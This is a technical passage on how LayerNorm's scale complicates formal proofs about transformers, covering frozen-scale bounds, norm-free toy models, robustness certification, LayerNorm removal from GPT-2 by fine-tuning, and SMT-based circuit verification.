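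The example with two cancelling value vectors shows how much this can help. Call the two tokens H and T, and let w be the attention on H. Then σ² = 1 + 8(2w − 1)², so σ is 3 when all the attention is on one token and 1 when it is evenly divided. Suppose the head attends equally to 100 positions, each of which independently holds H or T with equal probability.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of at most 34 or at least 66 tokens being H is no more than 1.2%. Exact counting gives 0.18%. On all other inputs, w is between 0.35 and 0.65, so σ is between 1 and 1.31. The best constant for this band has an error of at most 13%, compared with 50% for the full range. If the frozen model is right by a margin larger than this error on 97% of inputs, the original is right on at least 95.8%.

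In this example, a longer context makes the proof easier. With 400 positions, the same 1.2% failure rate allows a band from 1 to 1.10. A worst-case proof would not get easier, because an input of 400 copies of H still gives a σ of 3.

The calculation is rigorous for this toy model because we defined its inputs to be independent. It also relies on the head attending evenly. If the head put nearly all its attention on one position, w would be close to 0 or 1 and σ close to 3. A proof that covers several normalizations or positions must add up their failure shares. Early positions also have few tokens to average over.

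Ignoring rare inputs is reasonable because training does little to improve a model's accuracy on them. For example, an input in a Max-of-K task could be 62, 62, …, 62, 63. If increasing a token by one multiplies its attention weight by 3.4, as in the Max-of-4 models, the single 63 gets 53% of the attention among 4 numbers but only 15% among 20. The model may then answer 62, but fewer than one in 10³⁴ random sequences of 20 numbers have this form.

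### A probabilistic proof with exact scales

For a one-head model, a probabilistic proof does not need a frozen scale. Gibson derived a bound of this type for a Max-of-K model without LayerNorm. The bound has been extended to a model with a first normalization, using the scale table, but only in an unpublished sketch.

The position-by-position proof showed that the model prefers a wrong answer w to the correct answer m exactly when a sum of terms c(tⱼ,j), one for each position, is positive. If the tokens are independent, then for any positive number λ,

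P(Σⱼ c(tⱼ,j) > 0) ≤ Πⱼ E[exp(λ·c(tⱼ,j))].

This is a Chernoff bound. Each factor on the right is an average over the tokens that could occupy one position, so a program can compute the whole product from at most V·n terms, with the exact σ(t,j) in each. Every λ gives a valid bound, so an optimizer can search for a good one without affecting the proof.

Fixing the query and the maximum makes the tokens dependent. If we also fix which positions hold the maximum, the remaining tokens are independent and equally likely to be any smaller number. The proof then bounds the failure probability by adding the probabilities for all wrong answers. This sum may count some inputs more than once, but it includes every failure. The method is most useful for long inputs, where checking every sequence is impossible.

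### How far the case for freezing goes

The best evidence for freezing the scale comes from *Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2023). The paper calculates feature vectors, which are directions in the residual stream that matter for a given task, once by differentiating through LayerNorm and once ignoring it. The cosine similarity between the two versions was never below 0.998. The paper also proves that for a random feature vector with normally distributed entries, the average angle between the two is less than 2 arccos√(1 − 1/(d − 1)), where d is the model's width. This bound is about 4 degrees for GPT-2 small and 21 degrees for a model of width 32.

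This, together with the small range of σ in GPT-2's first layer and the simpler algebra, makes freezing a good tool for understanding a model. But the cosine measures only direction. Dunefsky and Cohan note that LayerNorm's gradient depends on the length of its input, so the size of a feature's effect still varies with σ. Size matters a great deal in attention because of the exponential in the softmax. Their theorem also describes an average over random directions, and a trained model may use exactly the directions for which the theorem fails.

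The scale differs by position and depth, so a single constant for the whole model would be a poor choice. There is also evidence that trained models use σ. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) that some neurons in the last layer adjust the model's confidence mainly by changing the final σ.

*Re-Examining LayerNorm* shows that the division can do useful computation by itself, such as separating extreme values from normal ones. In the folding example, adding (0, 8, 0, −8) to x lowered the layer's input from 2 to 0.86. Subtracting the same vector lowers it to 1.04, so the layer can detect a large change either way along a direction that its folded weights ignore. With σ frozen at 3, the input is 2 in all three cases, so the layer can't detect the change.

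Freezing the divisor can also leave out part of the effect of removing a large entry from the stream. Removing the entry would normally reduce the divisor, which makes all the remaining entries larger. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports setting four unusually large entries to zero at the inputs to certain attention layers of a 340-million-parameter model. The model's score on one benchmark fell from 38.3% to 2.3% when the normalization recomputed its divisor, and to 7.0% when the divisor kept its old value. Most of the drop occurred even with the old divisor, so rescaling was only part of the cause.

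Nanda thinks treating the scale as constant is principled if the model doesn't compute with it and "pretty broken" if it does. A model that uses σ as a signal has to vary it, which makes the band from a to b wide. In a proof with a valid error bound, this failure shows up as low certified accuracy, and the theorem is still true.

A proof can divide a wide band into several narrower ones, each with its own constant. Eight bands are enough to cover a σ between 1 and 3 with an error below 8%, so one normalization at one position requires checking eight cases. However, a second-layer attention head reads a normalized vector at every position, and each has its own σ. For an input of 20 tokens, the proof would have to check 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations of bands unless it could rule most of them out.

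## Small models trained without the LayerNorm scale

The most common way to deal with the LayerNorm scale in proofs about toy models is to train the models without LayerNorm. A theorem about such a model is exact, whereas a proof that freezes σ after training has to account for how freezing changes the model. The theorem's implications for models with LayerNorm have to be worked out separately.

### Adding up separate paths

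Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe small transformers without MLPs using equations that ignore LayerNorm. They justify this by noting that everything in LayerNorm except a variable scaling can move into the neighbouring weights. For a model with one layer, the logits at position n are then

W_U W_E tₙ + Σ_h Σⱼ A_h(n,j) · W_U W_OV,h W_E tⱼ.

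Here tⱼ marks which token is at position j, W_E converts it to its embedding, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and A_h(n,j) is the attention that head h pays to position j. The first term is the direct path from the current token to the logits. Every other term is a path through one head. Each product of matrices is a fixed table with a row and a column for each token, so a program can compute it from the weights alone. The Max-of-K proofs start from tables like these.

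With LayerNorm, the model would divide the term for position j by the scale at that position, then divide the whole sum by the final scale. The final scale depends on all the paths together, so nobody could compute one path's contribution without knowing the others. Elhage and colleagues expected that batch normalization could replace LayerNorm, because it folds into the weights completely.

### Modular addition

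Gross and colleagues left both LayerNorm and MLPs out of their Max-of-K models. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues included an MLP in the models they studied in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). These models receive two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and output the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. Each model has one layer, with a residual stream of width 128, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. ReLU is the only nonlinear step, because there is no LayerNorm and attention is constant, with the heads always giving a and b equal weight.

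The input to each neuron is, to a good approximation, a part that depends on a plus a part that depends on b. This sum makes the rest of the analysis possible:

1. The model represents each number as a point on a circle, at an angle of k times the number, for a few frequencies k. (One unit of angle is 1/59 of a full turn.)
2. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point at the angle halfway between them, k(a+b)/2, or directly opposite. Its distance from the centre is |cos(k(a−b)/2)|.
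3. Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency. All neurons with the same frequency receive the same factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, and ReLU lets a positive factor through. What remains depends on a and b only through their sum.
4. The neurons' contributions to the logit for answer c then approximate an integral, with each neuron as one rectangle under the curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)).

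The integral runs over a full circle, and its value is largest when c is the correct answer.

The proof bounds the difference between the rectangles and the integral. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The first part is linear, and the curve for the second has a slope of at most 2, so the rectangles' widths and their distances from the points where their neurons evaluate the curve limit the error. A program can compute this bound in one pass over the neurons, without running the model on the 3,481 pairs of inputs. The bound holds for every a, b and c.

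For the four frequencies of the main model, the proved bounds on the relative error are between 0.48 and 0.70, while the actual errors are between 0.03 and 0.05. Any bound below 1 is informative, but these are loose because the proof cannot use the partial cancellation of errors between neighbouring rectangles. They bound the error in the MLP's approximation of an integral, not the model's accuracy.

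Putting back a LayerNorm without a bias just before the MLP would leave the approximation as good as before. It would divide the inputs of all neurons by the same positive σ, so their ReLU outputs would be divided by σ too. This would, however, change the size of the MLP's output relative to the skip path.

A LayerNorm before attention could break step 2. Suppose the points for a and b are at angles of 0 and 90 degrees. If they have equal lengths, their average is at 45 degrees, and doubling this gives 90, the correct angle for the sum. If LayerNorm divides the first by 3 and the second by 5, the average is at 31 degrees and doubling gives 62. This is an error of 28 degrees, and the 59 possible answers are only about 6 degrees apart. A trained model might avoid this by giving all numbers nearly the same σ. Checking this in a proof would take a table of only 118 scales, one for each of the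 59 numbers in each of the two positions.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) also designed and ran compact proofs, for networks trained on group operations such as modular addition.

### What happens to certified bounds without the division

Researchers who certify behaviour near a single input were already removing LayerNorm's division by σ in 2020. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first method for proving that a transformer's answer stays the same when the embedding of a word changes slightly, and applied it to models that classify reviews as positive or negative. With standard LayerNorm, the method certified almost nothing because its lower bound on σ was too small.

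The scale σ is computed from the squares of the centred entries, and the lower bound on a square is zero whenever the entry's range includes zero. In the first LayerNorm example, the centred vector is (5, −1, −1, −3) and σ is 3. If each entry can move by up to 4, the ranges are 1 to 9, −5 to 3, −5 to 3 and −7 to 1. The smallest possible squares are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so interval arithmetic can only prove that σ is at least 0.5. The resulting bound on the normalized first entry is 9/0.5 = 18, although no normalized entry can exceed 1.73 at this width. If the entries can move by 5, every range includes zero and only ε keeps the lower bound on σ above zero. With GPT-2's ε, the bound on the normalized first entry is then over 3,000.

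Shi and colleagues therefore trained models with a modified LayerNorm that subtracts the mean and applies the gain and bias but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They compared it with standard LayerNorm and with no normalization. For changes to one word in a sentence, the certified share in the table is the certified radius divided by the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer. Yelp and SST are review datasets.

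| Data and layers | Accuracy: standard | Modified | None | Certified share: standard | Modified | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 91.7% | 91.5% | 91.4% | 0.13% | 48% | 49% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 92.0% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 0.016% | 14% | 15% |
| SST, 1 layer | 83.0% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 0.082% | 69% | 71% |
| SST, 2 layers | 82.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 0.017% | 50% | 50% |

Removing the division changed accuracy by at most one percentage point and raised the certified share by a factor of several hundred or more. The certified radius rose by a smaller factor. For the one-layer Yelp models, it rose about 25-fold, from 0.019 with standard LayerNorm to 0.483 without the division. The share is the fairer comparison because the nearest word that changes the answer is about 15 times farther away in the standard model. A LayerNorm directly after the embeddings cancels their overall size,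 so nothing stops the embeddings from growing.

Deeper models remain hard to certify even without the division. With three layers, the modified models' certified share falls to 7% on Yelp and 29% on SST. Shi and colleagues also considered large pretrained models such as BERT too difficult to certify tightly with the methods of the time.

### Left and right in small vision-language models

*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) is a more recent case. A CLIP-style model has one transformer for images and another for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Here, an image is a row of ten pixels containing one or two objects, and a caption says, for example, that object 17 is on the left of object 19. The test is whether the model picks the right caption for pairs of objects that never appeared together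 in training.

Yamamoto and colleagues first trained models with LayerNorm and MLPs, which learned the task. They then trained a one-layer version without either, which behaved similarly, and used this simpler model to study the mechanism. A special class token at the start of the image collects the information for comparison with the text. Without LayerNorm, the main part of the class token's attention scores splits exactly into the four token and position parts in the scale table.

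The part that combines the class token's embedding with the pixel's position rises or falls steadily from left to right. This gives some heads a preference for the object on the right, whichever object it is. To test whether this matters, the experimenters set individual parts to zero in a trained model with 20 objects:

| Part set to zero | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Token with position | 55% |
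| Position with position | 81% |
| Query bias with position | 81% |
| All three | 50% |

At 50%, the model still recognizes which two objects are present but can only guess their order.

With LayerNorm, the first-layer scores have nine parts, because LayerNorm's bias combines with everything else. Yamamoto and colleagues call this decomposition approximate, since the scale dividing each part still depends jointly on token and position. The formula is an exact identity, like the one Kamoda and colleagues derived for GPT-2. The approximation comes from treating a part as purely positional when its divisor also depends on the token. A table of scales would show how large this effect is. It would need only 211 entries, 21 for each of the ten pixels and one for the class token.

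Yamamoto and colleagues leave the decomposition for deeper layers, where the stream also contains the output of earlier layers, to future work. In the first layer of a larger model with LayerNorm and MLPs, they find the same left-to-right slope in three of the nine parts. This is some evidence that the mechanism carries over, although it concerns the shape of the scores and doesn't show how much the larger model relies on them.

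### Weights built by hand

Another group of proofs concerns what transformers can compute in principle. To prove that some transformer can do a task, one only has to write down suitable weights, so no training is needed. One can also choose the weights so that LayerNorm does not disrupt the computation. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects such constructions and notes that some omit LayerNorm, while others work around it.

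The standard workaround stores every value twice, once as x and once as −x. The mean of the vector is then always zero, so centring has no effect. If LayerNorm has no bias and the same gain everywhere, it can only multiply the vector by a positive number. Storing each true-or-false value as (1, −1) for true and (−1, 1) for false can make that number constant too, because every entry then squares to 1 and σ is 1 for every input.

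This complete example computes whether two statements p and q are both true. The stream has six entries, (p, −p, q, −q, r, −r), where p and q are 1 for true and −1 for false. The answer r starts at 0. We take a gain of 1 and ignore ε.

1. Before the MLP, four entries have a square of 1 and two are zero, so σ² is 4/6 for every input and σ is about 0.816.
2. One neuron adds the normalized p and q and applies ReLU. Its value is 2/0.816 = 2.45 if both are true and 0 otherwise.
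3. The output weight multiplies this by 0.816, which gives 2 or 0. The output bias subtracts 1, so r becomes 1 if both are true and −1 otherwise. A second output writes −r.
4. All six entries are now 1 or −1, so the next LayerNorm has a σ of exactly 1.

For example, when p is true and q is false, the stream goes from (1, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0) to (1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1). Both scales are known in advance, so the construction can undo them with fixed weights. The pairs are essential because if the stream held only (p, q), centring would turn both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), and the model could not distinguish two true statements from two false ones.

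Attention can disturb this arrangement. If a head averages the values 1, 1 and −1 from three positions, it writes the pair (1/3, −1/3), and σ now depends on the input. LayerNorm still preserves the sign because it only multiplies by a positive number. A proof that needs only the sign, for example to determine whether most positions hold the value true, therefore still works.

Yang and colleagues also describe constructions that use the division. If an MLP first clips every entry to δ or −δ, LayerNorm with ε set to zero turns the entries into exactly 1 or −1, however small δ is. This lets a model detect a tiny difference between two numbers. With GPT-2's ε and a δ of 0.001, the result would be about 0.3 instead of 1.

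These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them, and there is no reason to expect σ to be constant in a trained model.

### Keys that no query can select

A model trained without the division may have to solve its task differently, because the division can help the model compute. In *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) identify one ability LayerNorm adds. They call a key unselectable if no query can give it the highest attention score, and prove that every key strictly inside the convex hull of the others is unselectable.

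Without LayerNorm's division, a key can lie inside the convex hull of the other keys, and no query can then give it a higher score than all of them. For example, suppose three keys are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the score is the query times the key. A positive query scores 3 highest and a negative query scores 1 highest, so 2 never scores higher than both. In more dimensions, a key inside the hull is a weighted average of other keys, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and cannot exceed the highest of them. LayerNorm's division gives all centred vectors the same length, which places them on a sphere, where no point is inside the hull of the others.

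Brody and colleagues tested this with a four-layer language model of width 8, trained on Wikipedia. Without the division, between 32% and 51% of the keys in each layer were unselectable, compared with none when the division was included. The model without the division also had a higher loss during training and on new text.

They add that the effect matters mainly in small models, because a vector is less likely to be inside the hull of the others in higher dimensions. The objection is therefore weaker for large language models, but it still applies to the toy models that proofs are usually about.

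Whether this matters for a toy model depends on the task. In the Max-of-4 models, scores rise with the number for nearly every query, so 30 almost never scores higher than both 0 and 63, but the task never requires it to. Looking up an arbitrary number on request would be harder without LayerNorm at small widths, and the model might need several heads or another method.

### Whether the algorithm carries over

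A certified accuracy for a norm-free model still holds for that model, whatever a model with LayerNorm would have learned. It also shows that the proof technique works on a trained network. The objection applies to using the norm-free model's algorithm to explain models with LayerNorm.

That step calls for care because small changes in architecture can change the algorithm a model learns. Yip and colleagues describe earlier work by Zhong and others on modular addition, in which models learned one of two algorithms, called "clock" and "pizza", depending on how far their attention was fixed in advance. Only the pizza algorithm has the factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)| in its logits.

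Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two models work in the same way. The experiments by Shi and colleagues show that small classifiers can do without dividing by the LayerNorm scale, but not that classifiers with and without this division use the same method.

A better test would be to train models with and without LayerNorm on the same task, from many random seeds, and repeat the whole analysis on both. For the left-right task, this would mean setting the token-with-position part to zero in the model with LayerNorm and keeping every σ at its original value. If accuracy again fell towards 50%, the larger model would depend on the same mechanism. The scores alone cannot show this, because a later layer might not use the first layer's output.

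Compact proofs offer a stricter test, because their bounds are high only if the model works the way the proof assumes. One could train Max-of-4 models with a first normalization, use the scale table in the proof, and compare the certified accuracy with that of the norm-free models. Similar certified accuracy would be strong evidence that both kinds of model use the same algorithm. A much lower result for the normalized models would be harder to interpret, because they might have learned something else or the proof's handling of σ might have loosened the bound. Models this small can be checked by brute force, which could at least rule out a drop in their true accuracy.

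Heimersheim removed the LayerNorm division from GPT-2 by fine-tuning. This approach starts from an algorithm the model learned with LayerNorm in place, although the fine-tuning may still change that algorithm.

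## Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning and proving facts about the result

Replacing GPT-2's LayerNorm scales with constants one at a time, with a little training after each replacement, produces a norm-free model that predicts text almost as well as the original. Replacing all the scales at once fails, even with further training. Heimersheim found that the loss stays far above 20 or stops being a valid number, while guessing at random among GPT-2's tokens would give 10.8.

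### One normalization at a time

Heimersheim developed the procedure on GPT-2 small, and Baroni and colleagues extended it to all four sizes of GPT-2. Both treat the LayerNorm before each attention layer as two copies, one for queries and keys and one for values, because the values are more sensitive to a frozen scale. GPT-2 small therefore has 37 scales to replace: three in each of its 12 blocks, plus the final one. In the later version, the steps are:

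1. Fine-tune the model for a few steps with LayerNorm in place, on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data.
2. In the first block's MLP normalization, replace σ with its current average over the training text. This constant then stays fixed, so the normalization is now an affine map: a fixed matrix plus a fixed vector.
3. Train for two to six steps, during which the loss usually jumps and then falls again. Then move on to the next block.
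4. After the last MLP, do the same for the query and key copies, then the value copies, then the final normalization.
5. Continue training for a while, then fold each affine map into the weights that follow it.

In GPT-2 small, all the replacements happen between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks, they happen between steps 50 and 722 of 800.

The first position needs special care because its σ is so much larger than the others. Heimersheim gave it a separate constant, along with the tokens that mark the end of a text, and withdrew these exceptions towards the end of training. Baroni and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training loss:

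penalty = λ · average of (σ − σ̂)².

Here σ is the scale at each position just before the final normalization, and σ̂ is its average over all positions except the first one and the end-of-text tokens. The penalty pushes all positions towards the same scale. An early version without the penalty worked for GPT-2 small but not for the larger models.

### Losses up to GPT-2 XL

Fine-tuning on OpenWebText lowers a model's loss on that dataset even if LayerNorm stays in place. Baroni and colleagues therefore trained a control version of each model for the same number of steps without removing LayerNorm.

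| Model | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Loss, original | Loss, control | Loss, norm-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 157 million | 1.5 | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 medium | 259 million | 3.5 | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 large | 310 million | 8 | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 413 million | 26 | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

Removing LayerNorm raises the loss by 0.067 for the small model and 0.025 for XL compared with the control. This is a relative drop of about 6.5% in the typical probability of the correct token for the small model and 2.5% for XL. Longer fine-tuning does not eliminate the difference.

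Heimersheim's best GPT-2 small was fine-tuned for longer, on roughly 500 million tokens, and came closer to its control, with a loss of 3.000 against 2.966. It scored 29.5% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how well a model continues everyday descriptions, and the control scored 30.0%. Heimersheim estimates that a loss difference of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

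Similar median losses can hide rare failures. On The Pile, a broader collection of text that includes computer code, the norm-free GPT-2 XL has a median loss of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Three samples out of 10,000 account for the difference in means. They contain characters such as tabs that never occur in the fine-tuning data, and the loss on single tokens reaches the millions.

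A final LayerNorm would have made such losses impossible. It limits the stream's length to about √d, which limits the size of every logit and therefore the loss. In the norm-free model, the logits grow with the stream, whose length has no such limit. Three bad samples in 10,000 would barely affect a theorem about accuracy, but a theorem about average log-loss would have to account for them. A worst-case bound on the logits would also have to cover stranger inputs than these.

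### The final normalization and overconfidence

The norm-free models are also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, average entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened.

A newer removal method suggests part of the reason. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, mix each LayerNorm with a fixed affine map and let a single gate g shift the mixture for all layers together:

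output = g · (LayerNorm) + (1 − g) · (affine map).

The gate starts at 1 and falls smoothly to 0, after which only the affine maps remain and one can fold them as before.

Without a final normalization, training provably keeps pushing the logits up. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 2 and the only other token has a logit of 1. The loss is 0.31. Doubling the final residual stream gives logits of 4 and 2, and the loss falls to 0.13 although the model has learned nothing new. Whenever the correct token has the highest logit, a small training step on that example makes the stream longer. With a final LayerNorm, doubling the stream doesn't change the logits or the loss, apart from the effect of ε.

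Baroni and colleagues' penalty does not prevent this growth, because it is zero whenever all positions have the same scale, however large. Kanavalau and colleagues instead pull the scale towards a fixed target. Their fully norm-free GPT-2 XL has a loss of 2.65 on The Pile, without the jump to 130, though its loss on OpenWebText is slightly higher, at 2.531 against 2.505.

The paper also offers a version that removes every normalization except the final one, and reports that this version is more stable. It may be the better choice for a proof about accuracy, because it removes all 24 scales inside GPT-2 small's blocks, which cause errors to build up, and keeps only the final scale, which is the easiest to handle.

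### What changes inside the model

In the versions of GPT-2 medium with LayerNorm, the length of the vector at the first position grows from about 500 to 3,600 in a single early layer. In the norm-free version, it stays between roughly 300 and 500 throughout. Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without the penalty on uneven scales, so the penalty cannot be the only cause.

The first position's role as an attention sink weakens much less. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention falls from 55% to 45%. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm, helps to create sinks. Dividing an extremely long vector by its length leaves a nearly constant vector with a few large entries, whatever the token was, which heads can reliably detect. The norm-free models no longer have this mechanism, yet most of the sinks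 survive, so the heads must have some other way to favour the first token.

Removing LayerNorm completely disables the neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found to regulate confidence through the final σ, because these neurons write to directions that the unembedding almost ignores. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the three strongest such neurons in the original GPT-2 medium with their average values, the entropy fell by over 3% and the loss changed by only 0.1%. In the norm-free model, neither changed, even though the neurons still have large weights. Disabling these neurons in the control version of GPT-2 small gave it the same entropy as the norm-free model but left a gap of 0.06 in the loss, so their inactivity does not fully explain the difference between the models.

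The clearest gain is in direct logit attribution, which estimates a head's effect on a logit with the final σ frozen. Its average error was 49% in the original GPT-2 small and 58% in the control. In the norm-free model the error is zero because the last step is affine. A proof can therefore treat the final logits as an exact sum of separate terms, as in the small models of Elhage and colleagues.

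Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what would happen if one replaced an internal vector with the vector from another input. Baroni and colleagues tested it on 480 prompts and found errors of about the same size with and without LayerNorm, which many researchers had blamed for the errors. The remaining nonlinear parts, softmax and the MLPs, are probably responsible, and a proof about a norm-free model still has to deal with both.

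### BandNorm and a small model that a solver can check

Somani used an SMT solver to measure how much removing normalization helps a proof. An SMT solver takes a set of logical and arithmetical conditions and either finds values that satisfy them or proves that none exist. To prove a property, one uses the solver to search for a counterexample, and the property holds if the solver proves that there is none.

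Somani's small model has about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It does two tasks: choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, and choosing a square or curly bracket to close a bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The proofs concern a circuit, meaning a few connections ("edges") of the model with all others set to zero, and establish four properties:

- The circuit gives the same answer as a short symbolic program on every input.
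- Changes to the input that should not matter do not change the answer.
- Removing any edge changes the answer for at least one input.
- The answer stays the same if every entry of the final stream moves by at most some radius.

LayerNorm's square root and division are awkward for such a solver, so Somani first designed a replacement called BandNorm. It centres the vector, separates the positive entries from the negative ones, adjusts each group to keep its total size within limits, and centres the result again. The output is an affine function of the input as long as the vector stays within one "branch", which requires, for example, that the same entries stay positive. The verifier therefore first proves that a perturbation cannot move the vector into another branch, and then that the answer cannot change within the branch.

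One trained model passed all the tests. When Somani trained another with the same design, the verifier could not decide the robustness property for either task. On 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, even a perturbation of 0.001 could cross a branch boundary. Somani found no perturbation that changed an answer. BandNorm is continuous, so crossing a boundary need not change its output much, but the proof method could not handle perturbations that cross one.

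Somani then trained a model without normalization, and the verifier proved it robust on both tasks at all four radii tested, from 0.001 to 0.01. The formulas were also shorter than those for the model with BandNorm, which Somani had designed for easy verification. For a five-edge circuit that closes quotations, the number of conditions per edge fell from about 113,000 to about 66,000. These figures do not compare the norm-free model with one that uses LayerNorm.

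### The exact robustness radius

Without a final normalization, the robustness property has an exact formula. The logit of token t is then an affine function of the final stream r:

ℓ_t(r) = u_t · r + b_t,

where u_t is the token's column of the unembedding matrix. Let y be the model's answer and t another candidate, and let m be the margin, ℓ_y − ℓ_t. Adding a perturbation η to the stream changes the margin by (u_y − u_t) · η. If no entry of η is larger than ε in size, the worst choice moves every entry by exactly ε in the direction that hurts. This lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of u_y − u_t, known as its L1 norm. The answer is therefore safe exactly when

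m > ε · ‖u_y − u_t‖₁,

and the largest safe radius is

ρ = m / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁.

With more than two candidates, ρ is the smallest of these ratios.

For example, let r = (3, 1, 5, 1) and u_y − u_t = (1, −2, 0, 1), with equal biases. The margin is 3 − 2 + 0 + 1 = 2 and the L1 norm is 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4, so the radius is 0.5. If each entry can move by up to 0.4, the worst perturbation lowers the first and last entries and raises the second, which leaves a margin of 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. At 0.5 the two tokens tie. The third entry doesn't affect the margin because its coefficient is 0.

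The same formula works for a model whose final LayerNorm has no bias, if one uses the folded weights. If it has a bias, as in GPT-2, the third entry matters again because changing it changes σ.

The radius gives how large an error in the final stream would be harmless, but not how large an error a given change to the input would cause there.

### Removal at GPT-2 scale

For the larger experiment, Somani used a model the size of GPT-2 small with two changes that make it easier to verify. In the MLPs, LeakyReLU, whose graph is two straight lines, replaces GELU. Sparsemax replaces softmax. Both turn scores into weights that sum to one, but sparsemax uses no exponentials and can give a position a weight of exactly zero.

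| Model | OpenWebText loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 design | 3.134 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, with LayerNorm | 3.197 |
| BandNorm as the only change | 3.318 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, LayerNorm removed | 3.206 |

Somani replaced all 25 LayerNorms one after another in a run of 5,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens, and completed the last replacement by step 3,400. The loss was 0.0087 higher than before removal. The original model was not trained for another 5,000 steps with LayerNorm in place, so this figure may understate how much removing LayerNorm raised the loss. In the experiments by Baroni and colleagues, extra training on OpenWebText lowered GPT-2 small's loss by 0.088 even with LayerNorm in place, although the model had not originally been trained on that dataset.

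The fixed scales range from about 0.031 in early layers to 0.303 near the output, a tenfold difference.

Folding the affine maps at first seemed to change the model because Somani had compared the two versions in a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three significant digits. Folding changes the order of the multiplications, which changes the rounding errors. For example, suppose every product is rounded to two digits, and an entry of 1.4 is multiplied by a gain of 1.4 and then by a weight of 3. The first product is 1.96, which rounds to 2.0, so the result is 6.0. Folding multiplies the gain by the weight first, which gives 4.2. Multiplying the entry by 4.2 then gives 5.88, which rounds to 5.9.

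When Somani folded in 64-bit arithmetic and compared in 32-bit, the largest difference in any logit was 0.00007, and the two versions always made the same top prediction.

The proofs avoid rounding by using fractions. LeakyReLU multiplies its input by one of two constants depending on the sign, and a program can determine the sign of a fraction exactly. There are no LayerNorm square roots to enclose in intervals, so each candidate logit is one exact fraction.

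The theorem applies to the model in exact arithmetic. Somani also compared its logits with those from the ordinary software, and the largest difference was about one in 100 million, but this measurement doesn't prove that every computer gives the same answer.

### What removal did not solve

An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both depend on the input. If the solver treats the input as unknown, it has to handle products of unknowns, which are much harder than sums. Multiplying attention weights by values creates more such products. Somani found that at GPT-2's width of 768, the resulting formulas remained intractable even after LayerNorm was removed.

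Somani replaced attention heads with short symbolic programs that use only the tokens and their positions to choose where to attend. Only the weights that determine what each head copies remain neural. Somani then trained those weights and froze the rest of the model, so that training could not make the model bypass the programs.

The final circuit has three edges, which run from the embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to one program head, and from the head to the logits. Somani proved all four properties for it on 1,280 listed prompts, half for each type of quotation mark. The smallest exact radius on any prompt is 0.0151 and the median is 0.0226. The whole check takes 67 seconds, whereas an earlier version, which kept every intermediate value as a solver variable, took over eight minutes to build the formula for a single prompt.

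The program works through the prompts one by one, so the amount of computation grows with the length of the list, and the proof is not compact in the sense of Gross and colleagues. It is closer to brute force in exact arithmetic, though it also provides the robustness radius, which running the model would not. For a single known prompt, the query–key products are ordinary numbers, so exact arithmetic could in principle evaluate a sparsemax head as well. The products become a serious obstacle when a proof must cover unlisted prompts. Somani reports a prompt outside the list on which the circuit gives the wrong answer.

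The full model doesn't depend on this circuit alone. Before any programs were installed, Somani disabled the two heads that an earlier version of the circuit used, and the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly. For the bracket task, the only circuit that got every prompt right on a fresh test used all 144 attention heads.

Errors also still grow with depth after LayerNorm is removed. An affine map with a fixed scale of 0.031 multiplies any error in its input by about 32, before the gain is applied. This factor is still large, but it is the same for every input, so a proof no longer needs a lower bound on σ. The general limit of √(d − 1) on the size of a normalized entry no longer applies.

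### Using the altered model as a stand-in

The main reason to treat a norm-free GPT-2 as a substitute for the original is that removing LayerNorm takes little training. Baroni and colleagues used between 0.3% and 1% of the original amount of training data, which seems too little for the model to relearn language from scratch, so most of what it does must come from the original weights. Heimersheim adds that the models adapt to a fixed scale fairly easily, which suggests that researchers who treat the scale as constant are not overlooking anything important.

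The two models can have similar losses and still give different answers. If each is right on 90% of inputs, they could disagree on 20%. A theorem proving 90% accuracy for the norm-free model would then guarantee only 70% for the original, because the disagreement has to be subtracted.

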